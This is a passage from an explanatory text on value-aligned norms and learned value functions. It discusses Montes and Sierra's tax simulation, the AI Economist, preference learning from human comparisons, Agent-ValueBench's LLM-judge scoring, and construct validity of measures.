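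Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, give a way to set the rates. For each value, someone judges how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and to skip it, each on a scale from −1 to 1. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value by half the difference between the two judgements. A prohibition gets the same number with the sign reversed, and a permission gets the obligation's number multiplied by a fraction that the designer chooses.

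In their example, agents come across rubbish in their path. For civility, cleaning it up gets 0.8 and leaving it gets 0, so an obligation to clean promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, cleaning it up gets −0.5 and leaving it gets 0.5, so the obligation scores −0.5. Civility has twice the weight of timeliness in this society, so the norm's total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5, or 0.3. An obligation to clean up all visible rubbish scores 0, and permission to kick rubbish aside scores −1, so the program chooses the first norm.

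This approach needs no simulation, horizon or assumption about which paths are likely. It can represent the view that an action is wrong regardless of its consequences. For example, a prohibition on unlawful seizures keeps its score even if one seizure would prevent five others. The approach is also practical for large rulebooks, since the 2018 program typically took less than four minutes with 5,000 candidate norms.

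The designer gives up the chance to find out that a norm backfires. Serramia and colleagues apply the 2023 method to survey answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic about divorce and about adoption by homosexual couples. The recommended norms permit both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibit both in Albania. These results reflect what respondents think of the actions, so they would be the same whatever effect the laws had on families.

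Adding up the scores of separate norms also ignores how the norms interact. In the two-worker city, whether the income tax helps equality depends on who gets the revenue. The tax adds the same amount to the total either way, because its rate is the same under any payout rule. The designer could declare the bad combination incompatible, but would have to know beforehand that it was bad. A simulation would show that it was bad, as long as the simulation modelled the payout and ran long enough to include it.

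## Equality and fairness in a simulated tax system

Montes and Sierra test their method on a simulated society that collects and redistributes taxes. Its 200 agents are simple programs, each given a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. Ten are evaders, which try to skip every tax payment. The simulation also divides the agents by wealth into five groups of 40, from poorest to richest.

At each step, the taxes go into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then pays everything back to the agents, including the evaders. Four norms regulate the process, with 12 adjustable numbers between them:

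- Tax rates: the fraction of its wealth that an agent in each of the five groups has to pay.
- Payout shares: the fraction of the fund that each group receives, which its members split equally.
- Catching: the probability of catching an evader at each step, with a ceiling of 50% because enforcement is difficult.
- Fine: how much a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax.

For each value, a program searches for the numbers that give the highest expected score in the final state, after ten steps, estimating the score from 500 simulated runs. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random sets of norms, gives higher-scoring sets a better chance of becoming parents, and blends the parents' numbers to make new sets. The best five sets survive unchanged into the next round. The search stops when a set scores above 0.9, when 50 rounds pass without improvement, or after 500 rounds.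 The "optimal" norms are the best the search found before it stopped, and better ones may exist.

### The two formulas

For equality, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality in income or wealth. It is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large population owns everything. For n agents with wealth x₁ to xₙ:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) ÷ (2 × n² × average wealth)

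equality score = 1 − 2 × Gini

If two people own 10 and 30, the difference of 20 counts once in each direction, so the differences sum to 40. The average is 20 and n² is 4, so the Gini index is 40/(2 × 4 × 20), or 0.25, and the equality score is 0.5.

Fairness here means that tax evasion shouldn't pay:

fairness score = 2 × (share of evaders who are in the poorest group) − 1

The score is 1 if all ten evaders are in the poorest group and −1 if none are, so each evader who enters or leaves the group changes the score by 0.2. At the start, about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest group by chance, so the score is about −0.6.

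### What the search found

The table below gives the scores under each set of norms, with the corresponding Gini index and share of evaders. "No norms" is the baseline, in which nobody pays anything. The last two rows and the combined score are explained later.

| Norms chosen to maximise | Equality | Gini index | Fairness | Evaders in poorest group | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No norms) | 0.34 | 0.33 | −0.59 | 20.5% | −0.22 |
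| Equality | 0.95 | 0.025 | −0.28 | 36% | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 96.5% | 0.56 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.145 | 0.88 | 94% | 0.66 |
| Worse of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 87% | 0.56 |

These are the norms themselves, with rates and shares in order from the poorest group to the richest:

| Norms chosen to maximise | Tax rates (%) | Payout shares (%) | Catching | Fine |
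|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% |
| Combined score | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% |
| Worse of the two scores | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% |

Under the norms for equality, all five groups pay tax at fairly similar rates and receive fairly even shares of the fund. Richer agents pay more in absolute terms, so the agents' wealth converges. But in the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of the evaders finish as the richest agents. An evader who escapes keeps all its wealth and still receives a payout. With a 44% chance of getting caught at each step, only about three evaders in a thousand would escape all ten times, so the rich ones are presumably those who haven't been caught recently.

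*Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, acknowledges that the fairness formula doesn't explicitly capture these rich evaders, but says the result "clearly goes against our sense of what a fair tax code should produce". The formula treats an evader in the second-poorest group the same as an evader who is the richest agent.

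The 2021 version also concludes that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness, whereas pursuing fairness is somewhat congruent with equality. But compared with the row for no norms, the equality norms raise the fairness score by 0.31, from −0.59 to a still low −0.28. The fairness norms raise the equality score by slightly less, 0.26, from 0.34 to 0.60. This suggests that pursuing either value helps the other, as the formulas measure them.

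The norms for fairness work in a less obvious way. One might expect them to rely on catching and fining evaders, but their catching rate is about the same as in the norms for equality and their fine is slightly lower. Much of the work is done by moving wealth between groups. To see how, suppose that everyone pays and that each agent begins with the average wealth of its group. After one step, the agents own:

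| | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| After a step of the equality norms | 23 | 38 | 51 | 65 | 76 |
| After a step of the fairness norms | 13 | 54 | 92 | 54 | 44 |

Under the fairness norms, the richest agents lose half their wealth in one step and the middle group nearly doubles its wealth. Montes and Sierra explain that evaders rise into the upper groups if they escape and fall into the lower ones if they are caught, so the middle consists mostly of agents who pay. Sending the money to the middle group keeps it away from evaders. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so an evader who lands in it has little chance of leaving.

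This harms law-abiding agents, but the harm does not affect the fairness score. The poorest group has 40 places and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 law-abiding agents are stuck there too. Law-abiding agents in the upper groups lose most of their wealth because some of their neighbours might be evaders. Most law-abiding agents end up in the lower half of the original range of wealth.

### What each formula misses

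The Gini index measures relative differences in wealth and does not depend on the total. If two people go from owning 10 and 30 to owning 10 each, half of the wealth has disappeared and nobody is better off, but the equality score rises from 0.5 to 1. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Some egalitarians accept that the second situation is better in one respect, but few would say it is better overall.

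Levelling down can't occur in the simulation because the fund returns everything it collects plus 5%, so total wealth rises whatever the norms are. The gap in the formula would matter in a city where high taxes led people to work less or move away.

The Gini index also does not depend on which agents are rich, and this affects the simulation. Suppose that 190 law-abiding agents own 50 each and the ten evaders own 100 each. The equality score is 0.91. If the evaders own nothing instead, the score is 0.90. Maximising the equality score therefore slightly favours making evaders twice as rich as everyone else over leaving them with nothing.

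The fairness formula has the opposite limitation, since it depends only on which group the ten evaders are in. If the evaders own 49 each and everyone else owns 50, the score is a perfect 1, although the evaders have lost almost nothing. The score is also 1 if the evaders own 1 each, one law-abiding agent owns nearly everything, and the remaining 189 own 2 each.

The state in which evaders own 49 and everyone else owns 50 also has an equality score of 0.998. The two formulas don't conflict in principle, since a single state can come close to the maximum on both. But it is difficult to find norms that lead to such a state when the authorities catch at most half of the evaders at each step.

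### Combining the two values

Montes and Sierra combine the two values by multiplying their scores. If both scores are negative, they make the product negative, because it would otherwise be positive and wrongly indicate success.

The rule works well when both scores are positive, but it goes wrong when only one is. Suppose that equality and fairness are both at −0.1, so the combined score is −0.01. If fairness then rises to 0.9 and equality stays the same, the combined score falls to −0.1 × 0.9, or −0.09. The large improvement in fairness makes the result worse because, when equality is negative, a higher positive fairness score makes the product more negative.

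In the experiment, the norms for equality improve both values compared with no norms, but the combined score falls from −0.22 to −0.26. A designer who looked only at the combined score would conclude that the society was better off without taxes.

The search still reached a region where both scores are positive, and the norms it found there look like a decent compromise, with 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness. But the search starts from a society where fairness is negative, and while fairness is negative, the product of the two scores rises as equality falls. One simple fix is to convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1 before multiplying. In the example above, the product would then rise from 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20, to 0.45 × 0.95, or 0.43.

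Montes and Sierra also offer a measure that doesn't involve multiplication. They call a set of values compatible to degree d under some norms if the alignment with every value is at least d. The degree of compatibility is thus the lowest alignment score among the values. It is −0.28 under the norms for equality, 0.60 under the norms for fairness, and 0.71 under the norms for the combined score.

A designer can also search for the norms that maximize the lower of the two scores. This search found norms that score 0.74 on both values. Montes and Sierra concede that one could see this as little improvement over the norms optimized for the combined score, which score only 0.03 lower on equality and 0.14 higher on fairness. The norms from this search have the harshest fine of all four sets, yet they put fewer evaders in the poorest group than the norms optimized for fairness, which have the same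 catch rate and a much lower fine.

Under the compromise, the society in the plotted run splits into two classes, one above 50 units of wealth and one below, with all the evaders in the lower class. Neither score measures this split. A society in which half the agents own 37 and half own 63 would get the same equality score of 0.74. Someone who values equality because they dislike class divisions might well prefer a more even spread with the same Gini index.

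Compatibility is also based on averages over many runs, so it doesn't guarantee a compromise in any one of them. Suppose some norms produce an equality score of 1 and a fairness score of 0 in half the runs, and the reverse in the other half. Both values average 0.5, so they are compatible to degree 0.5, even though one of them scores 0 in every run. Averaging the worse score from each run would give 0. Montes and Sierra note that the two calculations differ, and they optimise the first.

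A search for norms can also keep the values separate instead of combining them first. Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2022), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, use much the same tax scenario but look for a collection of norm sets. A set of norms belongs in the collection if no alternative is better for one value without being worse for another. Economists call such a collection a Pareto front. The decision-maker then chooses from it, and so makes the trade-off between the values openly instead of leaving it to a formula.

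In a version with five values, the government wants equality and the middle group wants fairness. The other three groups have more self-interested values. The richest wants the largest possible share of total wealth, the fourth wants the largest gains, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The norms that are best for the richest group give it 99.9% of the wealth. The equality score is then −0.60 and no lower, because the Gini index gets close to 1 only if a single agent owns everything, and here 40 agents share the wealth. Reading −0.60 as only moderately bad would therefore understate the inequality.

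When Riad and colleagues consider only equality and fairness, they find that prioritizing fairness leaves equality almost perfect, while prioritizing equality sharply lowers fairness. If this is right, the 0.74 that Montes and Sierra reached is far below what is possible. But their reported fairness scores go up to 7, and the formula Riad and colleagues print can't give a value above 1. A score of 7 would require four times as many evaders in the poorest group as there are in the whole society. Unless the scores are on some other scale, they can't be converted into shares of evaders, and it is hard to tell how strong the compromise is.

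### How much each norm contributes

Montes and Sierra also want to know which of the four norms are responsible for a good score. They use the Shapley value, which game theorists developed to divide a team's winnings among its members, because the norms interact and it isn't enough to remove one and see how far the score falls. A norm's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when it is added, across every order in which the norms could be introduced.

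In a made-up example, a society has only two norms, catching and fining, and its fairness score is 0 with neither, 0 with fines alone, 0.2 with catching alone, and 0.6 with both. If catching comes first, it adds 0.2 and the fine adds 0.4. If the fine comes first, it adds nothing and catching adds 0.6. Each norm's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.4 for catching and 0.2 for the fine. These add up to 0.6, the full improvement over having no norms, as Shapley values always do.

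For the equality norms, that improvement is 0.61, of which the tax rates account for 0.50 and the payout shares for only 0.03. For the fairness norms, the improvement is 1.52. Catching evaders, the payout shares and the fine each account for between 0.42 and 0.46, and the tax rates for 0.19. This supports the view that the fairness norms depend on how they redirect money about as much as on punishing evaders.

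Montes and Sierra infer from the figures for equality that the wealth distribution shrinks as soon as the society collects taxes. In the 2021 version, they say more specifically that most of the fall in the Gini index comes before the fund pays the money back. This seems to be a mistake, because the Gini index, like the relative gap under a flat tax, barely changes when everyone pays a similar percentage. For the five group averages used earlier, the index goes from 0.32 to 0.31 when the society collects taxes under the equality norms, and then to 0.21 when the fund pays them out.

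The payout shares get a low Shapley value, 0.03, because removing a norm means resetting its numbers to the baseline, which for the payout is an equal share for each group. The fund therefore still pays everyone when the norm is "absent". The 0.03 shows only that the optimised shares are hardly better than equal ones, not that payouts don't matter for equality, since abolishing them would lose most of the benefit.

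A Shapley value of zero can also mislead. The tax rates have a value of 0.00 for the combined score, although they range from 2% to 79%. Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm sometimes lowers the combined score and the fairness score, but never the equality score. A norm that raises a score in some combinations and lowers it in others can have an average effect of zero. The multiplication rule probably contributes to this. If the society collects taxes but catches no evaders, the evaders get richer and fairness is strongly negative, so the added equality from taxes makes the combined score worse.

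### An earlier attempt to include total wealth

In a project that predates both versions of this experiment, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, dealt with levelling down by including total wealth in the objective. In their simulation, agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses to earn coins. A planner sets income tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the agents. Both the agents and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, so the agents can change how much they work when the taxes change. The planner's objective is:

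equality × productivity = (1 − Gini × n/(n − 1)) × total coins

The Gini index of a small group can't reach 1, and the factor n/(n − 1) corrects for this. For two people with 10 and 30, equality is 0.5 and the total is 40, so the product is 20. If the second person's amount falls to 10, equality is 1 and the total is 20. The product is still 20, so levelling down no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower it either.

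For two agents, the product is always twice what the poorer one owns. For four, an extra coin adds 2 to the product if it goes to the poorest agent, about 1.33 if it goes to the next, about 0.67 if it goes to the third, and nothing if it goes to the richest, as long as their ranking stays the same. Anything the richest agent earns beyond what the second-richest has therefore raises the product only through taxes and trade, even though "equality times productivity" sounds like an even balance between the two goals.

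With simulated agents, the learned taxes improved the product of equality and productivity by 16% over a well-known formula for optimal taxation by the economist Emmanuel Saez. A later version, *The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), reports gains of 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. It also tests an objective that averages the agents' utilities and gives more weight to those with low incomes. The Saez taxes always score higher on this objective than a simplified version of the US federal income tax, but the federal tax often scores higher on equality times productivity, so the ranking of the two systems depends on which reasonable-sounding formula the designer picked.

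### What a toy model can show

Montes and Sierra don't present their simulation as a guide to tax policy. They chose the number of evaders arbitrarily, and their agents can't make decisions, so evaders always evade and everyone else always pays. They expect the best norms to change with the make-up of the society.

Because the agents make no decisions, high taxes look better in the simulation than they are. If the society taxed everyone at 100% and paid out equal shares, all 190 law-abiding agents would be exactly equal after one step, and total wealth would still grow by nearly 5%. In a real city, few people would keep earning money under such a tax. The rates of 60% to 80% in the tables are therefore not evidence that such rates would serve equality or fairness anywhere else.

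The simulation can show that a formula fails to capture a value. It only has to produce one state that scores well but that people who hold the value would reject, and the state doesn't need to be realistic. The society in which tax evaders are the richest agents and the equality score is 0.95 is a counterexample for anyone who thought the Gini index covered everything important about a fair distribution. Because the simulation records everything, researchers can also trace the failure to a particular term in the formula, which would be much harder with data from a real city. But the simulation can't show how often such failures occur or how large they would be in practice.

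Agents that learn make a simulation more informative because they can find strategies that nobody programmed. In the later *AI Economist*, for example, high earners learned to pay less tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. They didn't do this under the US federal schedule, where rates rise steadily with income and an uneven income brings no advantage. The learned taxes scored highest despite the avoidance, but Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for use in real policy.

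The 2020 version includes a test in which people played a version of the game for real money on Amazon's crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk. The learned taxes did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality and productivity, so the 16% advantage from the simulation did not carry over. They did better on the measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes, although Zheng and colleagues had not trained the planner to maximise that measure.

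## Learning the function from human judgements

To write a semantics function by hand, a designer has to know how every feature should affect the score, and the formulas in the tax simulation show how easy it is to overlook something. But people who couldn't write a formula for fairness can often look at two outcomes and tell which is fairer. So a designer can show people many pairs of outcomes or paths, ask which one in each pair better respects the value, and use a program to find a function that reproduces their answers.

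### From comparisons to scores

The program needs a rule that connects scores to answers. Researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If A(x) is the score of outcome x, then:

probability of choosing x over y = exp(A(x)) ÷ (exp(A(x)) + exp(A(y)))

Suppose the city asks residents which of two distributions of wealth, x or y, is more equal, and a candidate function scores x at 0.5 and y at −0.5. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65 and exp(−0.5) about 0.61, the model predicts that a resident will choose x with probability 1.65/2.26, or 0.73. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, so a resident who chooses x adds 0.31 to the total and one who chooses y adds 1.31. The program adjusts the function to make the total as small as possible. If 73 out of 100 residents choose x, the best-fitting function scores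 x about one point higher than y.

Only the difference between the two scores affects a comparison, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the result. Comparisons therefore can't locate the neutral point on Montes and Sierra's scale. Residents may agree that x is more equal than y when both are terrible, and the designer would have to ask separately whether they are.

Under favourable conditions, comparisons can determine the scores except for the neutral point. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for paths when the answers include how strongly one path beats the other, those strengths follow the model exactly, and a chain of comparisons links every path in the data to every other. The best-fitting function then differs from the true one only by a constant on those paths. If the true function is a weighted sum of features,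 comparing one more path than there are features can be enough, so four well-chosen paths would do for three features. But nobody knows beforehand whether the function has this form, and the paper's experiments used 7,000 comparisons in one environment and 10,000 in another.

### What a value means and how much it matters

The same work divides the learning into two tasks. The program first learns one scoring function for each value. Together, these functions form a grounding that the whole society is supposed to share. The program then learns a set of weights for each person, and the person's overall score for an outcome is the weighted sum of the outcome's scores on the values.

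For example, a driver can take a short route through the city centre, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, or a slower highway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route scores 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway scores −5.4. She takes the highway, even though efficiency matters more to her, because it saves a lot of fuel.

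A function fitted only to a driver's choices could predict that she takes the highway, but it would not show why. With a separate grounding, one can tell whether two drivers disagree about which routes are sustainable or only about how much sustainability matters. The program can learn the grounding from experts' comparisons and the weights from each driver's own choices. If a driver's priorities change, it has to relearn only her two weights.

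What the weights mean depends on the units, however. If the designer measures time in units half as long, the efficiency scores double to −3.6 and −4.2. The same two-to-one weights then give −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the highway, so the driver appears to prefer the city. A reader would need to know which units the program used to interpret "efficiency matters twice as much" as a fact about her.

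The approach also assumes that people agree on what each value means. According to the paper, this is realistic in parts of medicine but can fail, as with fairness, which the uHelp communities understood in two different ways.

### Swiss train travellers

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) apply the method to real choices. In a Swiss survey, 388 travellers each chose nine times between two train routes, which differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. Their program sorted the travellers into groups with similar priorities and learned a set of weights for each group, along with one grounding shared by all the groups.

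The program fitted the grounding and the weights together, because knowing how people rank outcomes on each value isn't enough to find the weights. Suppose a traveller likes a fast, expensive train best, a slow, cheap one second, and one that is in between on both speed and price least. The fast train scores 1 for speed and 0 for cheapness, and the cheap train scores 0 for speed and 1 for cheapness. The middle train could score 0.3 on both, or 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for cheapness, since either pair of scores ranks the trains correctly on each value. With the first pair, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for cheapness give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match her ranking. With the second, no weights can match it, because the middle train's total always lies between the other two.

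The table shows how well different fitting methods reproduced the travellers' choices, and how often the learned functions agreed with the researchers' definitions of the three values. Guessing would get half the choices right.

| Method | Choices reproduced | Agreement on time, cost and comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding first, then one set of weights | 75.0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Both together, one set of weights | 80.7% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
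| Both together, three groups | 84.5% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Both together, one set of weights, definitions weakly enforced | 89.5% | 64%, 90%, 95% |
| Choices only, ignoring the values | 96.4% | About half or less |

The perfect agreement does not show that the program learned what travellers mean by comfort, because the researchers generated the comfort judgements with rules instead of collecting them from travellers. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. The result therefore shows only that the program could recover a simple rule from comparisons.

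The rule also left comfort open in the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both counts. With one set of weights for everybody, the program put practically all the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this may be because, in the open cases, the program could rate a route as comfortable simply because travellers chose it. If so, the result is poor evidence that Swiss travellers care only about comfort, and the choices would have changed the meaning of comfort, which the separate grounding was supposed to prevent. The fourth row of the table is an extreme case of this. The program reproduced more choices, but in over a third of the comparisons its function for time efficiency contradicted the definition, under which the faster route is always better.

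When the program could use three groups, it put about 262 travellers in a group that prioritised comfort, 88 in one that prioritised time and 38 in one that prioritised cost. The survey also recorded why people were travelling, which the program did not use. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8%. Comparing the groups by reason for travel is a useful check on them because it doesn't depend on the researchers' definitions. The evidence is much stronger for business travellers (about 20 people, when 8 would be expected) than for shoppers (about 6, when 3 would be expected).

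The researchers chose the number of groups partly by judgement. The program always used as many groups as they allowed. Two groups scored best on their measure of accuracy and distinctness, but the researchers preferred three because the gain in accuracy was more noticeable.

### When several sets of weights fit

A function that perfectly fits a person's choices may still not reveal their priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this with simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. The simulation has three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort, and efficiency (short travel time). Inverse reinforcement learning is used to find weights on these values that would make the drivers' observed routes the best available.

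One kind of driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, which produced exactly the same routes even though the driver didn't care about sustainability. Faster roads in the simulation also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who wants only to save time behaves much like one who also wants to save fuel.

The mistake would start to matter if speed and fuel use were no longer linked. Suppose a new road takes one unit longer than the old one, saves four units of fuel and is equally comfortable. The driver has no reason to use it. But under the learned weights, the fuel saving raises the new road's score by 0.59 and the delay lowers it by 0.45, so the model predicts that the driver will switch.

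In the paper's other environment, simulated firefighters balance professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against saving lives above all else. These two values often conflict, and the program recovered their weights to within about 0.002. This suggests that a designer should ask people about situations where the values favor different choices, such as a slow route that uses little fuel, because more observations of ordinary driving wouldn't help.

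Choices also reveal little about the options people reject. If someone always takes action a when b and c are available, any function that ranks a highest fits the behaviour, whether b is nearly as good as a or far worse than c. Asking directly about b and c would resolve this, which is why the paper learns the grounding from comparisons and uses observed behaviour only for the weights.

### Language models as judges

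Collecting thousands of human comparisons is expensive, so some researchers have a language model do the scoring. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to evaluate AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The benchmark has 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks, with values taken from 28 systems in psychology. In each task, two values conflict, but the agent is not told this.

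For every task, an automated pipeline drafted two reference paths, one favouring each value, and psychologists reviewed and corrected them. The paths come with checkpoints, observable behaviours that distinguish the two values. A rubric turns the checkpoints into questions and describes the behaviour that earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each. A language model acts as the judge, reading what the agent did and assigning the points. The agent's score for a value is its weighted share of the available points. If two questions have weights 2 and 1, an agent that gets 2 points on the first and 1 on the second scores (2 × 2 + 1 × 1)/(2 × 2 + 1 × 2) = 5/6, or about 0.83.

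Unlike a semantics function, the rubric covers what the agent paid attention to, how it interpreted the evidence and which actions it took, as well as the resulting state of the world. An agent that reached a good result by ignoring a warning could lose points.

Dong and colleagues tested 14 models and found that the software around a model, called a harness, can change its scores a great deal. When they ran GPT-5.4 in the coding harness Codex instead of a basic one, its score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 to 8.48 out of 10. In 74% of 93 comparisons of the same model in different harnesses, the scores differed by more than a point. Models also showed different priorities when they answered multiple-choice questions than when they acted on corresponding tasks. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness doing a particular kind of task, so a designer who changes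 the harness has to measure again.

The researchers validated the benchmark in several ways, and the results support different claims:

- Psychologists scored 100 of the agents' paths with the same rubrics as the judge. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 and agreed in 92% of cases on which value the agent favoured, or that it was a near-tie. This supports using the judge in place of a human scorer, but if a rubric leaves out part of a value, both will miss it.
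- Six psychologists read 240 reference paths without knowing which value each was meant to express. Their majority verdict was right for 95%. The paths are therefore recognisable examples of their values, although somebody had designed them to be.
- In 1,200 real runs, the checkpoints that an agent met agreed with the rubric's verdict 90.6% of the time. Dong and colleagues count this as evidence of internal consistency only, because they derived the rubrics from the checkpoints.

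None of these checks tests whether an agent that scores well on privacy in the benchmark protects people's privacy elsewhere. A low score is also hard to interpret. Privacy averaged only 3.59 out of 10 in the set of everyday values, but every task that measures it also gives the agent a reason to favour something else, so the score depends on the competing values. Dong and colleagues recommend using the scores to describe agents under human supervision, not as targets for optimisation.

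### Features, disagreement and unfamiliar paths

Someone still chooses which features the learned function can use. The train study recorded four features of each route, but not crowding. The program therefore couldn't learn from any number of travellers' comparisons that comfort includes getting a seat, except through a recorded feature that happened to vary with crowding. The checkpoints in Agent-ValueBench similarly direct the judge to some behaviours and not others.

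People also give conflicting answers, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them can obscure the reason. Suppose that 60 of 100 members of uHelp judge community x to be fairer because give and take are balanced there, while 40 choose y because its volunteers share the work evenly. The best fit puts x about 0.4 points above y. The fit would be the same if all 100 members had the same idea of fairness and split 60–40 because they found the two communities hard to tell apart. In that case x really would be slightly fairer by their shared standard, but in the first case the members have two standards and the fitted score represents neither. Learning separate weights for each group doesn't solve this, because the members disagree about what the value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave learning a different meaning for each person to future work.

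The fitted function is also a proxy, and it can fail on paths unlike those people compared. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in a version of the firefighter simulation with 15 simulated agents. Functions learned from a fixed set of comparisons correctly predicted 91.5% of the agents' overall preferences in new comparisons. The researchers then trained a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximise the learned scores. Its behaviour was incompetent by the agents' true values, and it fell about 45 points short of the best achievable total for the worst-served set of priorities.

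The researchers got much better results by continuing to ask for comparisons during training, using paths that the policy had produced. Accuracy rose only from 91.5% to 96.8%, but the shortfall dropped to about 0.12, a much larger improvement than the rise in accuracy would suggest. The new comparisons probably helped because they covered the states the policy was now reaching. Errors in those states do the most damage, since training favours any path that the function overrates.

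Even with this feedback, the learned function for comfort agreed with the agents' own judgements only 74.8% of the time in a driving simulation with 28 agents. In the firefighter simulation, fewer than half of the policies learned for the groups were exactly optimal, though most of the rest came close. All the feedback came from simulated agents, which can answer any number of questions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that the method will have to work with fewer questions before people can use it in real applications.

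## Testing whether a feature measures fairness or welfare

A function can match a designer's intentions, or people's answers, and still be a poor measure of the value it is named after. Psychologists and social scientists have long worked on this problem because they study things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call these things constructs. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures its construct.

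*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms described in the literature on unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct and the number used to measure it. Computer scientists tend to overlook such mismatches because they mainly test whether a model predicts new data. But a model could predict next year's incomes perfectly even if income were a poor measure of welfare.

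### Income as a measure of welfare

Jacobs and Wallach discuss income as a measure of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. The same tests apply if the city makes the bolder assumption that a resident's income measures their welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them.

A reliable measure gives the same result as long as the thing it measures hasn't changed. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured income unreliably. It added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month window, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have found the problem by moving the window a few days and checking whether the measured income changed. Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, but not systematic ones. On dating websites,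 for example, men exaggerate their height more than women do, and adding more profiles wouldn't correct the difference.

A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. Income leaves out savings, so a retired couple who live comfortably on theirs look destitute. It also leaves out health, friendship and free time. The function used to convert income into welfare matters too. If the city treats welfare as proportional to income, an extra 1,000 adds as much for someone who earns 100,000 as for someone who earns 10,000. Using the logarithm of income instead, it adds nearly ten times as much for the poorer person. The city can't determine which function is right from income records alone.

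A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other, well-tested measures of the same construct. The city could compare incomes with a survey of how satisfied residents are with their lives. The retired couple would stand out as poor but satisfied, and the city might realise that it had forgotten savings. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly tested measure gives false security. For instance, income and spending may agree well, but both leave out unpaid care at home.

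A measure should also have discriminant validity, which means it is related to other constructs only as much as the construct it is meant to measure is related to them. Someone who moves to a region where wages and prices are both a third higher has a higher income but can't buy any more, so income partly measures local prices.

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts things that are related to the construct but that the designer didn't build into it. People with higher incomes tend to be healthier, which counts in favour of income as a measure. Jacobs and Wallach mention wealthy college students as an exception, since they have low incomes but are usually healthier than other people with such incomes. Again, the exception suggests that the measure leaves out wealth.

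Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Many American school districts measured teachers' effectiveness by changes in their students' test scores, and some used the results to decide who kept their jobs. This encouraged teachers to teach to the test. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in counting consequences as part of validity, because measures influence how people understand the construct. If the city published incomes under the heading "welfare" for twenty years, residents might start to think of welfare as income. One might object that consequences have nothing to do with accuracy, since a person's standing height can be correct even if a kitchen designer uses it to set the counter too high to reach from their wheelchair. Whether or not consequences count as part of validity, the city needs to know about them before it uses the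 measure.

A feature can be more or less valid depending on what it is used for. Income may be good enough for finding neighbourhoods in deep poverty but too crude for choosing between two tax schedules that leave people with similar incomes.

### Three ways to measure a fair prediction

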